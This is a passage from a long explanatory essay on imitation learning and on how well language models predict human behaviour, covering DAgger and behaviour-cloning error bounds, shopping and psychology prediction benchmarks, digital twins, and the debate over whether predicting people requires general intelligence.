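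Their remedy is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". A builder trains an imitator on ordinary recordings, lets it run, and asks the demonstrator what to do in each situation it reached. The builder adds these answers to the recordings, trains a new imitator on all of them, and repeats the cycle, keeping whichever imitator does best in validation. The extra loss is then at most about uTe plus a constant, where e is the error rate in the situations that the imitators reach, and u is the most loss that one wrong action can add if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. If the demonstrator can correct a mistake at once, u is about 1, and so is uTe for the hundred steps. But if the mistake can't be undone, as when the imitator has spent the whole budget on a forgery, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than for plain behaviour cloning.

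DAgger also needs a demonstrator who can say what to do in situations they would never have got into, and a half-trained imitator has to get into those situations first. This is worrying if the imitator has a live internet connection. The benefit also depends on the demonstrator. In *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty* (2026), where the demonstrators were optimisation programs, DAgger helped mainly when the program had full information. It brought only marginal gains with two other programs, and more than doubled the training time for one of them.

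### Can an imitator avoid the growth?

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that behaviour cloning from recordings alone can sometimes avoid the growth with length, provided it uses log loss. The log losses of the steps add up to the log loss of the whole run, so training estimates the probabilities of complete runs. If the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation, the demonstrator and the imitator face the same situations until the imitator first acts differently. The chance that this ever happens is therefore the same whether one follows the demonstrator's path or the imitator's, so the proof doesn't depend on how the imitator behaves afterwards.

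Suppose a learner chooses among N policies using n recorded runs, and the total score for a run lies between 0 and R. With probability at least 1 − δ, the imitator's expected score falls short of the demonstrator's by at most 8R × ln(2N/δ)/n. The number of steps doesn't appear in this formula. With a million candidate policies, a thousand runs, a pass-or-fail score and 95% confidence, the shortfall is at most 0.14, whether a run has 100 steps or 10,000. This is compatible with the quadratic bound, which takes the error rate per step as given and doesn't account for how much a thousand complete runs would reduce it.

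The result holds only if the total score doesn't grow with the length of the run. If every step earns points, the shortfall grows in proportion to T. The imitator also has to use the same parameters at every step, as language models do, because learning a separate policy for each step brings back another factor of T. Finally, the demonstrator's policy has to be among the candidates.

People are also hard to learn from because they vary in what they do. Halving the shortfall can take four times as many runs when the demonstrator chooses at random, compared with twice as many when the demonstrator is predictable. If every step also earns points, the number of runs needed can grow with the square of the length of the task. Foster and colleagues prove that asking the demonstrator questions during training, as DAgger does, can't remove this growth in general. The growth is linear if no single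 action makes much difference to the final score.

In their experiments on a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, longer runs did not make imitation noticeably worse. Longer runs did make it worse in a task that involved closing nested brackets, because longer strings required a more complicated demonstrator. All the demonstrators were neural networks, and each imitator had the same architecture as its demonstrator, so the researchers knew that a perfect copy was possible, which nobody can ensure when the demonstrator is a human.

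When no candidate matches the demonstrator, step-by-step training again produces the growth that Rohatgi and Block found. Methods like DAgger have the same problem because their objectives also add up losses step by step. Rohatgi and Block also prove, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no efficient algorithm can remove the growth entirely for one simple family of sequence models.

Some builders will want to copy what a person meant to do, without the slips. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) study a demonstrator whose actions are sometimes replaced by noise. A learner that must match the clean demonstrator from noisy recordings alone needs a number of runs that grows exponentially with their length. If noise replaces 1% of actions, it multiplies the number needed by about 2.8 for runs of 100 steps and by about 24,000 for runs of 1,000.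 If the learner can ask the noisy demonstrator about the situations it reaches, the growth is polynomial. An imitator of the human distribution doesn't have this particular problem, because it is supposed to make slips such as typing errors as often as people do.

### Steering wheels and robot arms

An imitator can copy a key press exactly, but it will always be slightly off when copying the angle of a steering wheel, which can take any value. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that these small errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even when the demonstrator is smooth and predictable and the system is stable, meaning that the effects of a small disturbance fade on their own.

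Their proof uses two systems that the imitator can't tell apart using the recordings. Each has a demonstrator whose corrections keep that system steady but would destabilise the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it would be a bad imitation. If the imitator is smooth and predictable and copies the recorded actions well, it will destabilise one of them. In a simulation of such a system, all the learned imitators eventually did worse than both a controller that did nothing and one that acted at random.

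In stable systems, one way to avoid this is to record a demonstrator who passes through a wide range of situations. Another is to have the imitator commit to several actions at once before observing again, which engineers call action chunking. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) proves that even fairly short chunks can stop the error from growing with the length of the task. Lazzati and colleagues attribute much of chunking's benefit to the use of older observations, which look more like the recordings because they date from before the imitator had drifted so far. This also helps explain why their imitators did so well with observations several steps old.

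Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the system is unstable, no method that learns from recordings alone can rule out exponential growth in the imitator's error. Whether this matters in practice depends on the task and the recordings. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, reports that systems trained on human recordings have also solved tasks that defeated the reinforcement learning methods tested alongside them. When an imitator fails, the survey recommends checking for other causes, such as recordings that don't cover the situations it meets, before blaming supervised learning itself.

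### Producing an action and knowing its probability

Even with unlimited recordings, the computation may be too hard. *On the Learnability of Discrete Distributions* (Kearns, Mansour and colleagues, 1994) introduced a theory that separates learning a generator, which produces samples from the distribution, from learning an evaluator, which calculates the probability of a given outcome. Taylor's distinguisher scheme needs only a generator, but retrodiction needs an evaluator.

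Taylor's product of two secret primes is easy to generate but hard to evaluate. A Sudoku puzzle with only one solution is the reverse, because a program can give any completed grid its correct probability, one or zero, even if it can't solve the puzzle.

Generating samples from a distribution and evaluating their probabilities can also differ in difficulty when a program has to learn the distribution from examples. In *Evaluation May Be Easier Than Generation*, Naor describes an example by Kearns and colleagues in which a program can efficiently learn to generate samples, but learning to evaluate their probabilities is computationally infeasible. Naor then gives a class of distributions for which learning to evaluate is easier than learning to generate.

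This affects how an operator can check a finished imitator. With only a generator, the operator has to sample about three million actions and see no virus to be 95% confident that the imitator's chance of releasing one is below one in a million. An evaluator can give the probability of any sequence of packets directly, but a great many sequences would release a virus, and the operator would have to find them all and add up their probabilities.

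Learning to generate is not always feasible either. Xiao proves in *Learning to create is as hard as learning to appreciate* that if yes-or-no rules are hard to learn from labelled examples, even when a program can efficiently produce the inputs, then learning to generate distributions is also hard. Cryptography provides such rules. Suppose a collector's software uses a secret 128-bit key to add a code to each listing. A few hundred listings could contain enough information to identify the key, but if the cipher is sound, an imitator would have to try up to 2^128 keys to find it, even with more recordings.

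## How well do current systems predict what people do in a given task?

Most of the limits in the previous section are worst cases, and real people may be easier to imitate. Since 2025, researchers have tested this on shoppers, volunteers in psychology experiments and people answering surveys. The tests differ in what counts as success. Suppose 70% of stamp collectors always buy online and the rest always go to fairs. You can predict the average if you know that most collectors buy online, but to predict one person you have to know which collectors go to fairs. A simulation reproduces the spread if 30% of its collectors go to fairs, regardless of which ones. Current systems predict averages best. They are much worse at predicting individuals, and their answers usually vary less than people's unless they have been trained to match human variation.

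### The next click

Online shopping is the closest activity to buying stamps that researchers have studied in detail. *OPeRA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) used a browser extension to log 692 Amazon sessions from 51 shoppers over four weeks. It then gave language models the history of a session, the current page and a profile of the shopper, and asked them to predict the next action. A prediction counted only if it matched exactly, down to the button clicked or the words typed into the search box. GPT-4.1, the best of four models, got about 22% right. Claude Opus 4.6, a later model, got 25.69% right on this task in *Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation* (2026).

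Most of the errors were clicks on the wrong button. The models also hardly ever predicted that a shopper would end the session. Real shoppers did so in 40 of the 902 test cases, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 never predicted this. Wang and colleagues suspect that developers have optimised such models to complete purchases.

Lu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?*, measured how much training on human clicks improves a model's predictions. Their ShopCART dataset contains 230,965 actions from 31,865 Amazon sessions. They fine-tuned (trained further) a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, to predict each action from what came before it, which is behaviour cloning. For a second version, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet invent a plausible reason for each action and trained the small model to give a reason before acting.

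*ShopMind* (Hou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests a more elaborate system of the same name on the same two datasets. The system keeps a written record of what the shopper believes, intends and is unsure about. At each step, a large language model proposes four actions and predicts what would follow over the next two steps. The system then picks the action that best fits the shopper, using a second model trained on real shopping logs to choose between actions that fit about equally well. The table shows how often each system predicted the next action exactly.

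| System | ShopCART | OPeRA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, instructions only | 4.25% | 4.10% |
| DeepSeek-R1, instructions only | 11.86% | 15.74% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned on human actions | 16.67% | 32.04% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned with invented reasons | 17.26% | 35.14% |
| ShopMind | 31.29% | 41.22% |

After fine-tuning, the small model beat much larger ones that had only instructions. It also learned some human habits. When a shopper misspelled a search as "tee conector", it correctly predicted a second search for "tee connector", while Claude predicted a click on a product. The last row is not strictly comparable with the others, because a different team prepared the data and ran the tests. That team's own fine-tuned baseline scored 20.83% on ShopCART and 29.38% on OPeRA, so ShopMind's advantage over plain behaviour cloning is ten to twelve percentage points. Some of that advantage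 may come from its stronger language model.

It is hard to judge how poor a score of 41% is, because nobody knows what a perfect imitator would score. Lu and colleagues note that shoppers make semi-random clicks and typing errors that even the same person might not repeat. Their models also read a simplified text version of each page, while the shoppers saw product photographs. As with the collector who could see the back of the stamp, some of what the person reacted to is missing from the imitator's input.

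Exact matching also penalises variety. An imitator that chose among the three stamp-buying options with the human probabilities would match a collector 0.70² + 0.25² + 0.05² = 55.5% of the time, whereas one that always bought online would match 70% of the time. Customer-R1, a rival system in Hou and colleagues' comparison, had the second-highest accuracy on ShopCART, at 28%, but predicted no purchases correctly. It predicted very well when people would leave, and 86% of the sessions in that dataset end that way.

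### Shopping without a person to follow

In all of these tests, the model saw the real shopper's history at every step, so its own mistakes never affected later steps. An imitator working alone has to continue from its own previous actions. *UserArena* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested systems both ways, using 64,729 sessions from 11,010 users of a large Asian shopping platform.

Given real histories, the best system predicted 32% of actions and Customer-R1 predicted 31%. Their results differed much more when they shopped on their own. The researchers compared what simulated and real shoppers did after looking at a product, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a variant of KL divergence that is always finite. The divergence was 0.016 for the best system and 0.195 for Customer-R1. Even the best system's average session length was off by 1.7 actions, compared with a real average of about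 nine.

Hou and colleagues also found that next-step accuracy is a poor guide to behaviour over a whole session. When they removed ShopMind's two-step lookahead, its accuracy on logs from the Taobao shopping site fell only from 53.6% to 50.8%, but real and simulated sessions diverged nearly twice as much in which actions followed which.

Zhao and colleagues' own system did best in UserArena. They first trained a model by behaviour cloning. The model then wrote its own answers, and a teacher model that had been given the shopper's overall intentions corrected each answer word by word. As in DAgger, the model gets corrections on its own output, but it is trained only on pages that real shoppers reached, and the corrections come from another model.

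To test predictions of average behaviour, the team also used 10,000 simulated users to repeat a controlled experiment in which the platform had compared two ways of ranking products. Their simulator produced 71% of the real change in the click rate. GPT-6 Sol, a much more capable general model, produced 158%, GPT-6 Luna 215%, and an untrained version of the small model almost none. The test covered only one pair of rankings, so the simulator's good result could partly be luck. Still, the shoppers simulated by the GPT-6 models reacted much more strongly than real ones, which suggests that general ability isn't enough to predict the size of a reaction.

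### Choices in the laboratory

Psychology experiments usually give volunteers only a few options, so it is practical to score the probability of every choice. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) turned 160 experiments into text to create Psych-101, a dataset of 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people. They fine-tuned the language model Llama 3.1 70B to predict those choices and called the result Centaur.

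Centaur is a version of Llama that was fine-tuned on data from 90% of the participants and tested on the rest. Its average log loss was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama before fine-tuning and 0.56 for the specialised models that psychologists had built for particular tasks. This means Centaur typically assigned a probability of about 64% to the choice a person made, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the specialised models. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment.

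Centaur also had a lower loss than Llama in experiments that were not in its training data. One replaced a story about spaceships with one about magic carpets, and Centaur's loss was 0.51, compared with 0.63 for Llama. Another added a third option to a task that Centaur had seen with two, and Centaur's loss was 0.42, compared with 0.62. On logical reasoning, which the training data did not cover at all, it was 1.65, compared with 1.92.

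These tests again gave the model a real person's history. When Centaur ran without one on a task where people choose between two sources of reward, it earned an average of 54.1 points, close to the human average of 52.8. In another task, some people plan ahead, some repeat choices that were rewarded, and some mix the two. Centaur's simulated participants included all three types. This is evidence that it can reproduce a range of human strategies and not only average behaviour.

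*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) gives a less favourable assessment of Centaur. One of its tests offers two options, which pay off 80% and 20% of the time. After 50 trials, the two swap without warning. People notice after a few trials and switch. Centaur predicted the recorded choices better than Llama did, but it adapted less well when it had to make its own choices. In some runs, it never switched.

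A model can predict well in this task and still act badly. Suppose someone picks one option for 53 trials, notices the swap, and picks the other for the remaining 47. A program that assigns probability 98/99 to people repeating their last choice has an average log loss of only 0.06 on this record. When the same program makes the choices itself, it switches at random moments unrelated to the rewards, and in 37% of runs it never switches.

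The recorded choices in this test came from a simple mathematical model of learning, so the result doesn't directly compare Centaur with people. Namazova and colleagues used human data for the task with two sources of reward, where Binz and colleagues had reported success, but the two teams looked at different aspects of Centaur's behaviour. Centaur came close to the human total, but it did not get better at finding the best option over successive trials, as people did. In a card-sorting test that was not in its training data, it made many more errors than people do.

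Other critics suspect that Centaur relies on shortcuts or has memorised patterns. Live Science and Neuroscience News reported a study by a team at Zhejiang University that raises this concern. Centaur's results on new experiments count against plain memorisation but don't rule out shortcuts, because a rule such as "people usually repeat their last choice" would help in many new experiments too. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) criticises Centaur for modelling behaviour without proposing any mechanisms of thought. That is a serious objection to a theory of the mind, but it matters less if the goal is only to imitate people.

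In Centaur's favour, *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) reports that theories built on its simulated choices can also hold for people. Each trial in those experiments was a separate choice between two options, so early mistakes had little chance to build up.

### Copies of particular people

Simulating one particular collector requires more than a good model of collectors in general. In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues used interviews with 1,052 people to simulate how each would answer a social science survey. Researchers now call such simulations of individuals "digital twins".

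*Twin-2K-500* (2025) asked more than 2,000 Americans over 500 questions and used the answers to build a digital twin of each person, a model meant to answer as that person would. It also asked some questions twice, because people don't always give the same answer. On new questions, the twins were 87% as accurate as people's own earlier answers were at predicting their later ones. For example, if people repeated 80% of their answers, a twin would get about 70% right.

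A twin can do well without closely copying the person, just by giving the answers most people give. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) therefore checks, for each question, whether people who scored higher than others also had twins that scored higher. The correlation was higher than the 0.08 for twins with empty profiles, but only about as strong as the correlation between height and intelligence.

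The way researchers calculate the correlation makes a large difference. Suppose nearly all collectors answer 6 out of 7 when asked if they enjoy finding a rare stamp, and 1 out of 7 when asked if they would burn an album. A twin that always gives the average answers will correlate almost perfectly with any one collector across the two questions, but it will have no correlation across collectors because it gives the same answers for all of them. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* attributes an earlier study's much higher figures to this difference in method.

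Some of the weakness comes from the human data. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) points out that people's answers are noisy and depend on context, which limits how well any twin can match them. But the models also make poor use of the information they are given about a person. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) introduces Psych-201, a larger dataset with 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people. Giving language models each participant's age, gender, nationality and education, along with any available diagnoses and questionnaire results, made almost no difference to how well they predicted that participant's choices. On OPeRA, GPT-4.1 was slightly more accurate without the shopper's profile.

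Hou and colleagues ran a more direct test by giving each system another shopper's profile. If a system uses the profile, its behaviour should then fit the real shopper less well. ShopMind's fit did get worse, but the plain fine-tuned model's fit got slightly better. Fine-tuning had brought that model's simulated behaviour closer to that of real shoppers, but not by teaching it to use their profiles.

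Many of the datasets researchers train on contain little about any one person. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (2025) describes a dataset with 2.9 million answers from 400,491 people, which is a lot of information about the population but an average of only about seven answers per person.

Training specifically on data about individuals improves predictions. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, 2026) describes Chiron, a model fine-tuned on questionnaires, personal writing and experiments. Given some of a person's answers or writing, Chiron predicted other answers that the researchers had held back. Its average accuracy over 29 areas of behaviour was 50.4%, compared with 39.3% to 41.8% for leading general models. The test included people and some areas of behaviour that were absent from its prediction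 training.

### Matching the spread

*SimBench* (2025) scores language models on how closely they predict the distribution of a group's answers to questions from 20 datasets. A model that gives every answer the same probability scores 0, and a perfect one scores 100. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of 45 models, scored 40.8. Most scored below 20, including ten that scored below 0.

In the stamp example, a guess that gives equal probability to each of the three ways of buying stamps has a total variation distance (see the previous section) of 0.37 from the human distribution. A score of 40 would correspond to a distance of 0.22. The slightly wrong imitator from the first table has a distance of 0.05 and would score 86.

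Simulated people are often too alike, and Ye and colleagues explain how this distorts experiments. Psychologists often report an effect as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. Suppose a discount raises collectors' average spending from £20 to £22. If the standard deviation is £10, d is 0.2, a small effect. If simulated collectors have the same averages but a standard deviation of only £1, d is 2, a very large effect and ten times the real one.

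Ye and colleagues trained Chiron to correct this. Researchers rarely publish each participant's answers, so the team created imaginary participants whose answers matched the averages, standard deviations and effects in published experiments. They then trained the model to produce similarly varied answers. For 25 effects from experiments it had not seen, its estimates of the effect size d were off by an average of 0.22, while leading general models were off by 1.25 to 3.9.

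This restores the amount of variation but not necessarily the distribution of answers. If half of a group answers 3 on a seven-point scale and half answers 5, the mean is 4 and the standard deviation is 1. A group of eighteen in which sixteen people answer 4, one answers 1 and one answers 7 has the same mean and standard deviation. Only the second group includes anyone with an extreme view, but a reader could not tell the two apart from the published figures.

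### What happens when a model becomes an assistant

The loss of variety may come partly from post-training, the further training that developers give a language model so that it follows instructions, reasons correctly or gives answers that users like. Before post-training, the model is a "base model", which has only learned to predict text, much of it written by people. Ye and colleagues cite earlier research in which training on human ratings made models' output less varied.

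Binz and colleagues compared base models with their post-trained versions on Psych-201. The base model gave higher probabilities to people's actual choices in almost every comparison. The differences were small on average, with a Cohen's d of 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for those trained to reason. But the gap has grown. For instruction-following Qwen models, it rose from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5, even though the base models kept getting better at predicting people.

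Lost variety is only part of the explanation. Suppose post-training changed the probabilities of the three ways to buy stamps from 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 to 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01. The average log loss would rise from 0.746 to 1.07, but the model's best guess would be right as often as before, because buying online would still be the most likely choice. Binz and colleagues found that the best guesses became less accurate too. They suggest that training for correct reasoning overwrites the mental shortcuts and biases that base models learn from human text.

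Further training can also make a model better at predicting people. Centaur, a fine-tuned model, predicted people better than the model it was built from on Psych-201 tasks it had never seen. The difference from assistant training is that Centaur's developers trained it to predict what people chose, whether or not the choice was good. A base model is therefore a better starting point for building an imitator than the assistant made from it.

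### Rare actions and long tasks

None of these studies measures how well a system predicts rare actions. Psych-101 has about 67,000 choices per experiment. If nobody took a particular action in 67,000 choices from the same situation, a builder could be 95% confident only that its probability is below about one in 22,000. The experiments also limit what people can do, for example to pressing one of two keys, so volunteers have no chance to do anything as strange as releasing a virus.

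People have far more freedom in an online shop, but researchers remove some of the unusual behaviour before testing. Wang and colleagues dropped some actions on rarely visited pages and all sessions with fewer than five actions. Their extension did not record the checkout page. ShopMind restricts the range further, because it can take only one of the four actions its language model proposes at each step.

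Even if rare actions were in the data, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, like average log loss, would barely reflect them. If people release a virus once in a million choices and an imitator does so a hundred times as often, the divergence rises by only about 0.00003, compared with a total of 0.016 for the best system in UserArena.

The tasks are also short. Shopping sessions in the three main datasets average between seven and eleven actions. Zhao and colleagues built the longest sequences by linking repeated visits from the same shopper, averaging 86 actions over about ten visits. By comparison, a single letter to a stamp dealer can take 2,000 keystrokes, and Hay's collector left the device connected for a year.

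## Does predicting people require general intelligence?

In the shopping tests, a small model trained on human clicks beat much larger ones, so a system can learn a lot about people without being very intelligent. But the small model still got most of the clicks wrong, and fixing some of those errors may require reasoning as broadly as people do. If so, a very accurate imitator would need general intelligence, and building one would no longer seem easier than building a utility maximiser.

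The argument that predicting people requires general intelligence starts from the premise that people choose by reasoning, which they can apply to almost any subject. A good enough predictor has to change its prediction whenever a person's reasoning would lead them to a different choice, and to do that it must be able to reason too.

### From auction searches to forgeries

Many choices take hardly any reasoning. Someone who wants a particular stamp and sits down at a computer will probably search an auction site, and a table of how often people take each action is enough to predict that.

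Experts are harder to predict. Suppose an expert examines scans of 100 stamps and correctly rejects the 10 forgeries. A predictor that uses only the forgery rate gives each stamp a 10% chance of being rejected, and its average log loss is 0.325. If it then learns that forgers often make the perforations too even, and 20 of the stamps have this flaw, 8 of them forged, its loss falls to 0.228. To get close to zero, it also has to identify the other two forgeries and the 12 genuine stamps with overly even perforations, which takes much of what the expert knows about paper, ink and printing.

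Predicting an expert's verdict on whether something is forged doesn't require the expert's general intelligence. A program trained on a large collection of labelled forgeries might match the expert's verdicts and be useless for anything else. Similarly, a pocket calculator can predict the total that a careful collector will write under a column of prices. A predictor has to reach the same result as the person, and on a single task a narrow method can often do that.

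Narrow methods stop working when the problems are too varied for anyone to train a program for each kind. A collector with an internet connection may have to interpret a customs rule or work out why a seller's story is inconsistent. An imitator that must match people on such problems, including ones nobody in the record faced, needs something close to their general ability. So the argument is much stronger for Hay's year-long internet connection than for a single well-defined job.

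### How much error has to go?

The answer also depends on how accurate the imitator has to be. No predictor, however intelligent, can have a lower average log loss than one that gives every action its true probability given the available information. If a collector tosses a fair coin to decide which of two lots to bid on, the lowest possible average loss for that choice is 0.69 nats, and even a simple predictor can reach it by giving each lot a probability of one half.

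For the three ways of buying stamps, the lowest achievable loss is 0.746. A predictor that gives each of them a probability of one third has a loss of 1.10. The slightly wrong imitator from the first table has a loss of 0.788, so it removes 88% of the avoidable loss using only three rough numbers.

The last part of the avoidable error can be much harder to remove. Suppose that one in fifty of the expert's recorded actions is a verdict on a stamp, and the rest are searches, clicks and typing. A predictor whose only information about forgeries is how common they are then has an average loss just 0.0065 higher than one with the expert's full knowledge. It can therefore get within 0.01 of the floor without the expertise, but would need the expertise to get within 0.001. Nobody knows where the floor is for real people.

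### Can predicting a text be harder than writing it?

Perfect prediction may require more intelligence than people have, as Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). GPTs are OpenAI's language models, which learn by predicting internet text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Many people had assumed that such a model could become no more intelligent than the people who wrote the text.

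Yudkowsky's first counterexample is a web page on which each line gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes themselves, such as "2,021, 43, 47". As in Taylor's example, the author only has to multiply, but the predictor sees the product first and has to factor it. If the primes have a hundred digits each, a predictor that can't do this has a log loss of roughly 225 on the first prime, compared with almost zero for one that can. The difficulty comes entirely from the order, because if the primes came first, predicting the product would take only multiplication. Similarly, a page that prints a message's hash before the message is easy to write but practically impossible to predict, because a computer can easily turn a message into this scrambled code but can't feasibly turn the code back into the message.

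Other authors report what they have observed. A scientist writes up an experiment after running it, while the predictor has to predict the results without running it. Authors may also spend hours on a passage that the predictor has to predict with a small, fixed amount of computation per token.

The text that GPTs learn to predict also includes people's mistakes and inventions. Yudkowsky points out that a mind that can predict a person's errors need not be prone to them itself. In one of his examples, someone makes up a string of nonsense words ending in "mongo". The speaker only had to say whatever came to mind. A powerful enough mind that had read the speaker's whole social media history might give "mongo" a probability of 20%, for a log loss of 1.6, while a predictor that gave it one in ten million would have a loss of 16. Yudkowsky concludes that the task GPTs learn is "harder than being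 an actual human", and that it would be surprising if they ended up thinking as humans do.

Some of these examples matter less for an imitator than for a model trained on text. Cohen's imitator predicts only the person's actions, and it observes what the person sees. When an auction ends, the imitator can read the final price on the screen, whereas a model trained on the collector's blog has to predict it. Prediction is still difficult when the person has information the imitator lacks, such as the message that produced a hash.

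Yudkowsky also says that GPTs have a much harder task than systems trained to fool a distinguisher, because those systems can choose their own primes and multiply them. That is true if the system writes the whole line. One commenter objected that fooling a distinguisher is even harder when the system has to complete a text that someone else began. If the line already starts with a product, the distinguisher will catch the system when it gives the wrong factors.

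### Harder at what level?

Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, replied that it makes no sense to call one task harder than another without saying how well each has to be done. Human brains also make predictions, for example about the signals that will arrive from the eyes. Doing that perfectly would require understanding everything that might come into view, so at the limit it is as hard as predicting the internet. Getting by as an ordinary person is clearly easier than predicting text almost perfectly, but Kulveit thought this comparison was uninformative. If the standard is what GPT-4 achieved, neither task is clearly harder, because a person would fail to predict text as well as GPT-4 does and GPT-4 would fail to get by as a person.

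Another commenter illustrated this with a version of rock paper scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Playing perfectly means breaking the encryption, which is in a sense harder than proving Fermat's last theorem, but winning a third of the games is easy.

The claim that predicting people requires general intelligence also has no definite meaning until someone says how accurate the predictions must be.

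Yudkowsky answered that he wrote the post only to reply to people who argue that an AI trained to imitate human text has no reason to acquire abilities that humans lack. He agreed that text prediction would not be harder than human tasks if both had to be done perfectly.

A predictor that gets better at factoring or forecasting will have a lower log loss, even once it is better at these than the person who wrote the text. This shows that training on human text need not stop at human ability, but not that an imitator needs human ability to be useful. A mediocre system can predict a text well enough for some purposes, even if a system with superhuman skill would predict it better.

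### Thinking about people or thinking along with them

Paul Christiano agreed that GPTs are predictors and would, in the limit, become much smarter than people, but asked how they would get their abilities before then. A model might work out the answer to a problem itself and use it to predict what a person will write, or it might reach the answer by predicting each step of a person's reasoning.

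Christiano's test compares two forecasts of how a news story will turn out. The model makes the first directly, and reaches the second by predicting what a person would write while reasoning step by step about the story. If the second is better, some of the model's ability comes from copying human thinking. With a stamp, you could ask the model to predict the expert's verdict directly, or to predict the expert's notes on paper, watermark and perforations first.

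Christiano expected direct forecasting and copying human steps to each do better in some respects. A direct forecast can draw on background knowledge that no person has, but copying human steps seemed the most useful approach for most economically valuable work. In the limit, a model would gain almost nothing from copying people's steps. Christiano expected AI to transform the world well before that point, so experiments would have to determine which method works better.

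This weakens the argument that a predictor must already be able to reason. Each line of written reasoning may be fairly easy to predict from the lines before it, and a model that has learned many such steps can follow them to conclusions it couldn't have reached in one step. But this works only if people write their reasoning down. A recording of clicks contains no reasoning, so Lu and colleagues tried to supply it by having a model invent a reason for each click.

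### People against models

By 2022, language models were better than people at predicting text. In *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022), Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues had 60 people read passages from the web one token at a time and guess what came next. They made 18,530 guesses and were right 29% of the time. GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same data, and even GPT-Neo-125M, a very small model, did better than every player. Practice made little difference. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and scored between 26% and 32%.

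A player's best guess doesn't show what probabilities they would give the other tokens, and nobody can write down a probability for each of 50,000 tokens. In a second experiment, 54 people therefore saw a passage with two possible next tokens, one real and one proposed by a small model, and estimated the chance that a given one was real. Shlegeris and colleagues used 1,640 of these comparisons to estimate human log loss, which was again worse than that of small language models. The method assumes that everyone has the same probabilities in mind and reports them in the way that earns the most points, which the researchers call questionable. They also found that the method could understate the loss by up to half a bit (about 0.35 in natural logarithms), but the gap between people and models was much larger.

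Most people regarded the models of the time as worse than humans at answering questions and writing code. So a system could beat people, on average, at predicting human text without being as intelligent. The players were at some disadvantage because they weren't used to text cut into tokens, and the models' lead shrank considerably when the researchers counted only whole-word tokens. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that the models may have won partly by storing more general knowledge than a person can, and that a good next-token predictor may still plan badly.

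A model can also predict text better than people do without predicting it the way they do. Readers tend to slow down at words they don't expect, so researchers compare the time people spend on each word with the probability a model gave it. According to *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025), models fit human reading data better at first as their next-word predictions improve, but this reverses with larger models. *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026) cites several studies in which larger models predicted text better but reading times worse. One possible reason is that the models' memory is far better than a reader's. A builder may have to make the model more forgetful to predict what a person expects to read.

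### What falling loss shows

The best evidence that prediction and general ability go together comes from OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released figures for its base models in November 2026. The figures give each model's log-perplexity (average log loss per token) on a set of the company's code that the models had not seen in training.

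GPT-3.5, which could hold a fluent conversation, had a loss of about 0.99. GPT-4, which could make good use of step-by-step reasoning, had a loss of about 0.91. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the models typically gave the correct token a probability of 37%, 40% and 47% respectively. Pachocki adds that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

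This fits the idea that a predictor needs more general ability as it gets closer to the floor. OpenAI expects that near the floor, smaller reductions in loss will bring larger gains in intelligence, much as the last 0.0065 in the forgery example required an expert's knowledge. But the figures don't show that lower loss caused the mathematical results. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that everything about these models was improving over the same period.

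Loss can also stay the same while ability rises. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which comes later in training. The table gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. The scores come from an index of general capability that Anthropic uses internally. Jared Kaplan is the chief science officer of Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI.

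| Model | Log loss per token | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicted text best of the four models but was less capable than o1 or o3. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's advantage over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning. A developer can therefore add a great deal of general ability without changing the base model's loss, which measures how well it predicts text.

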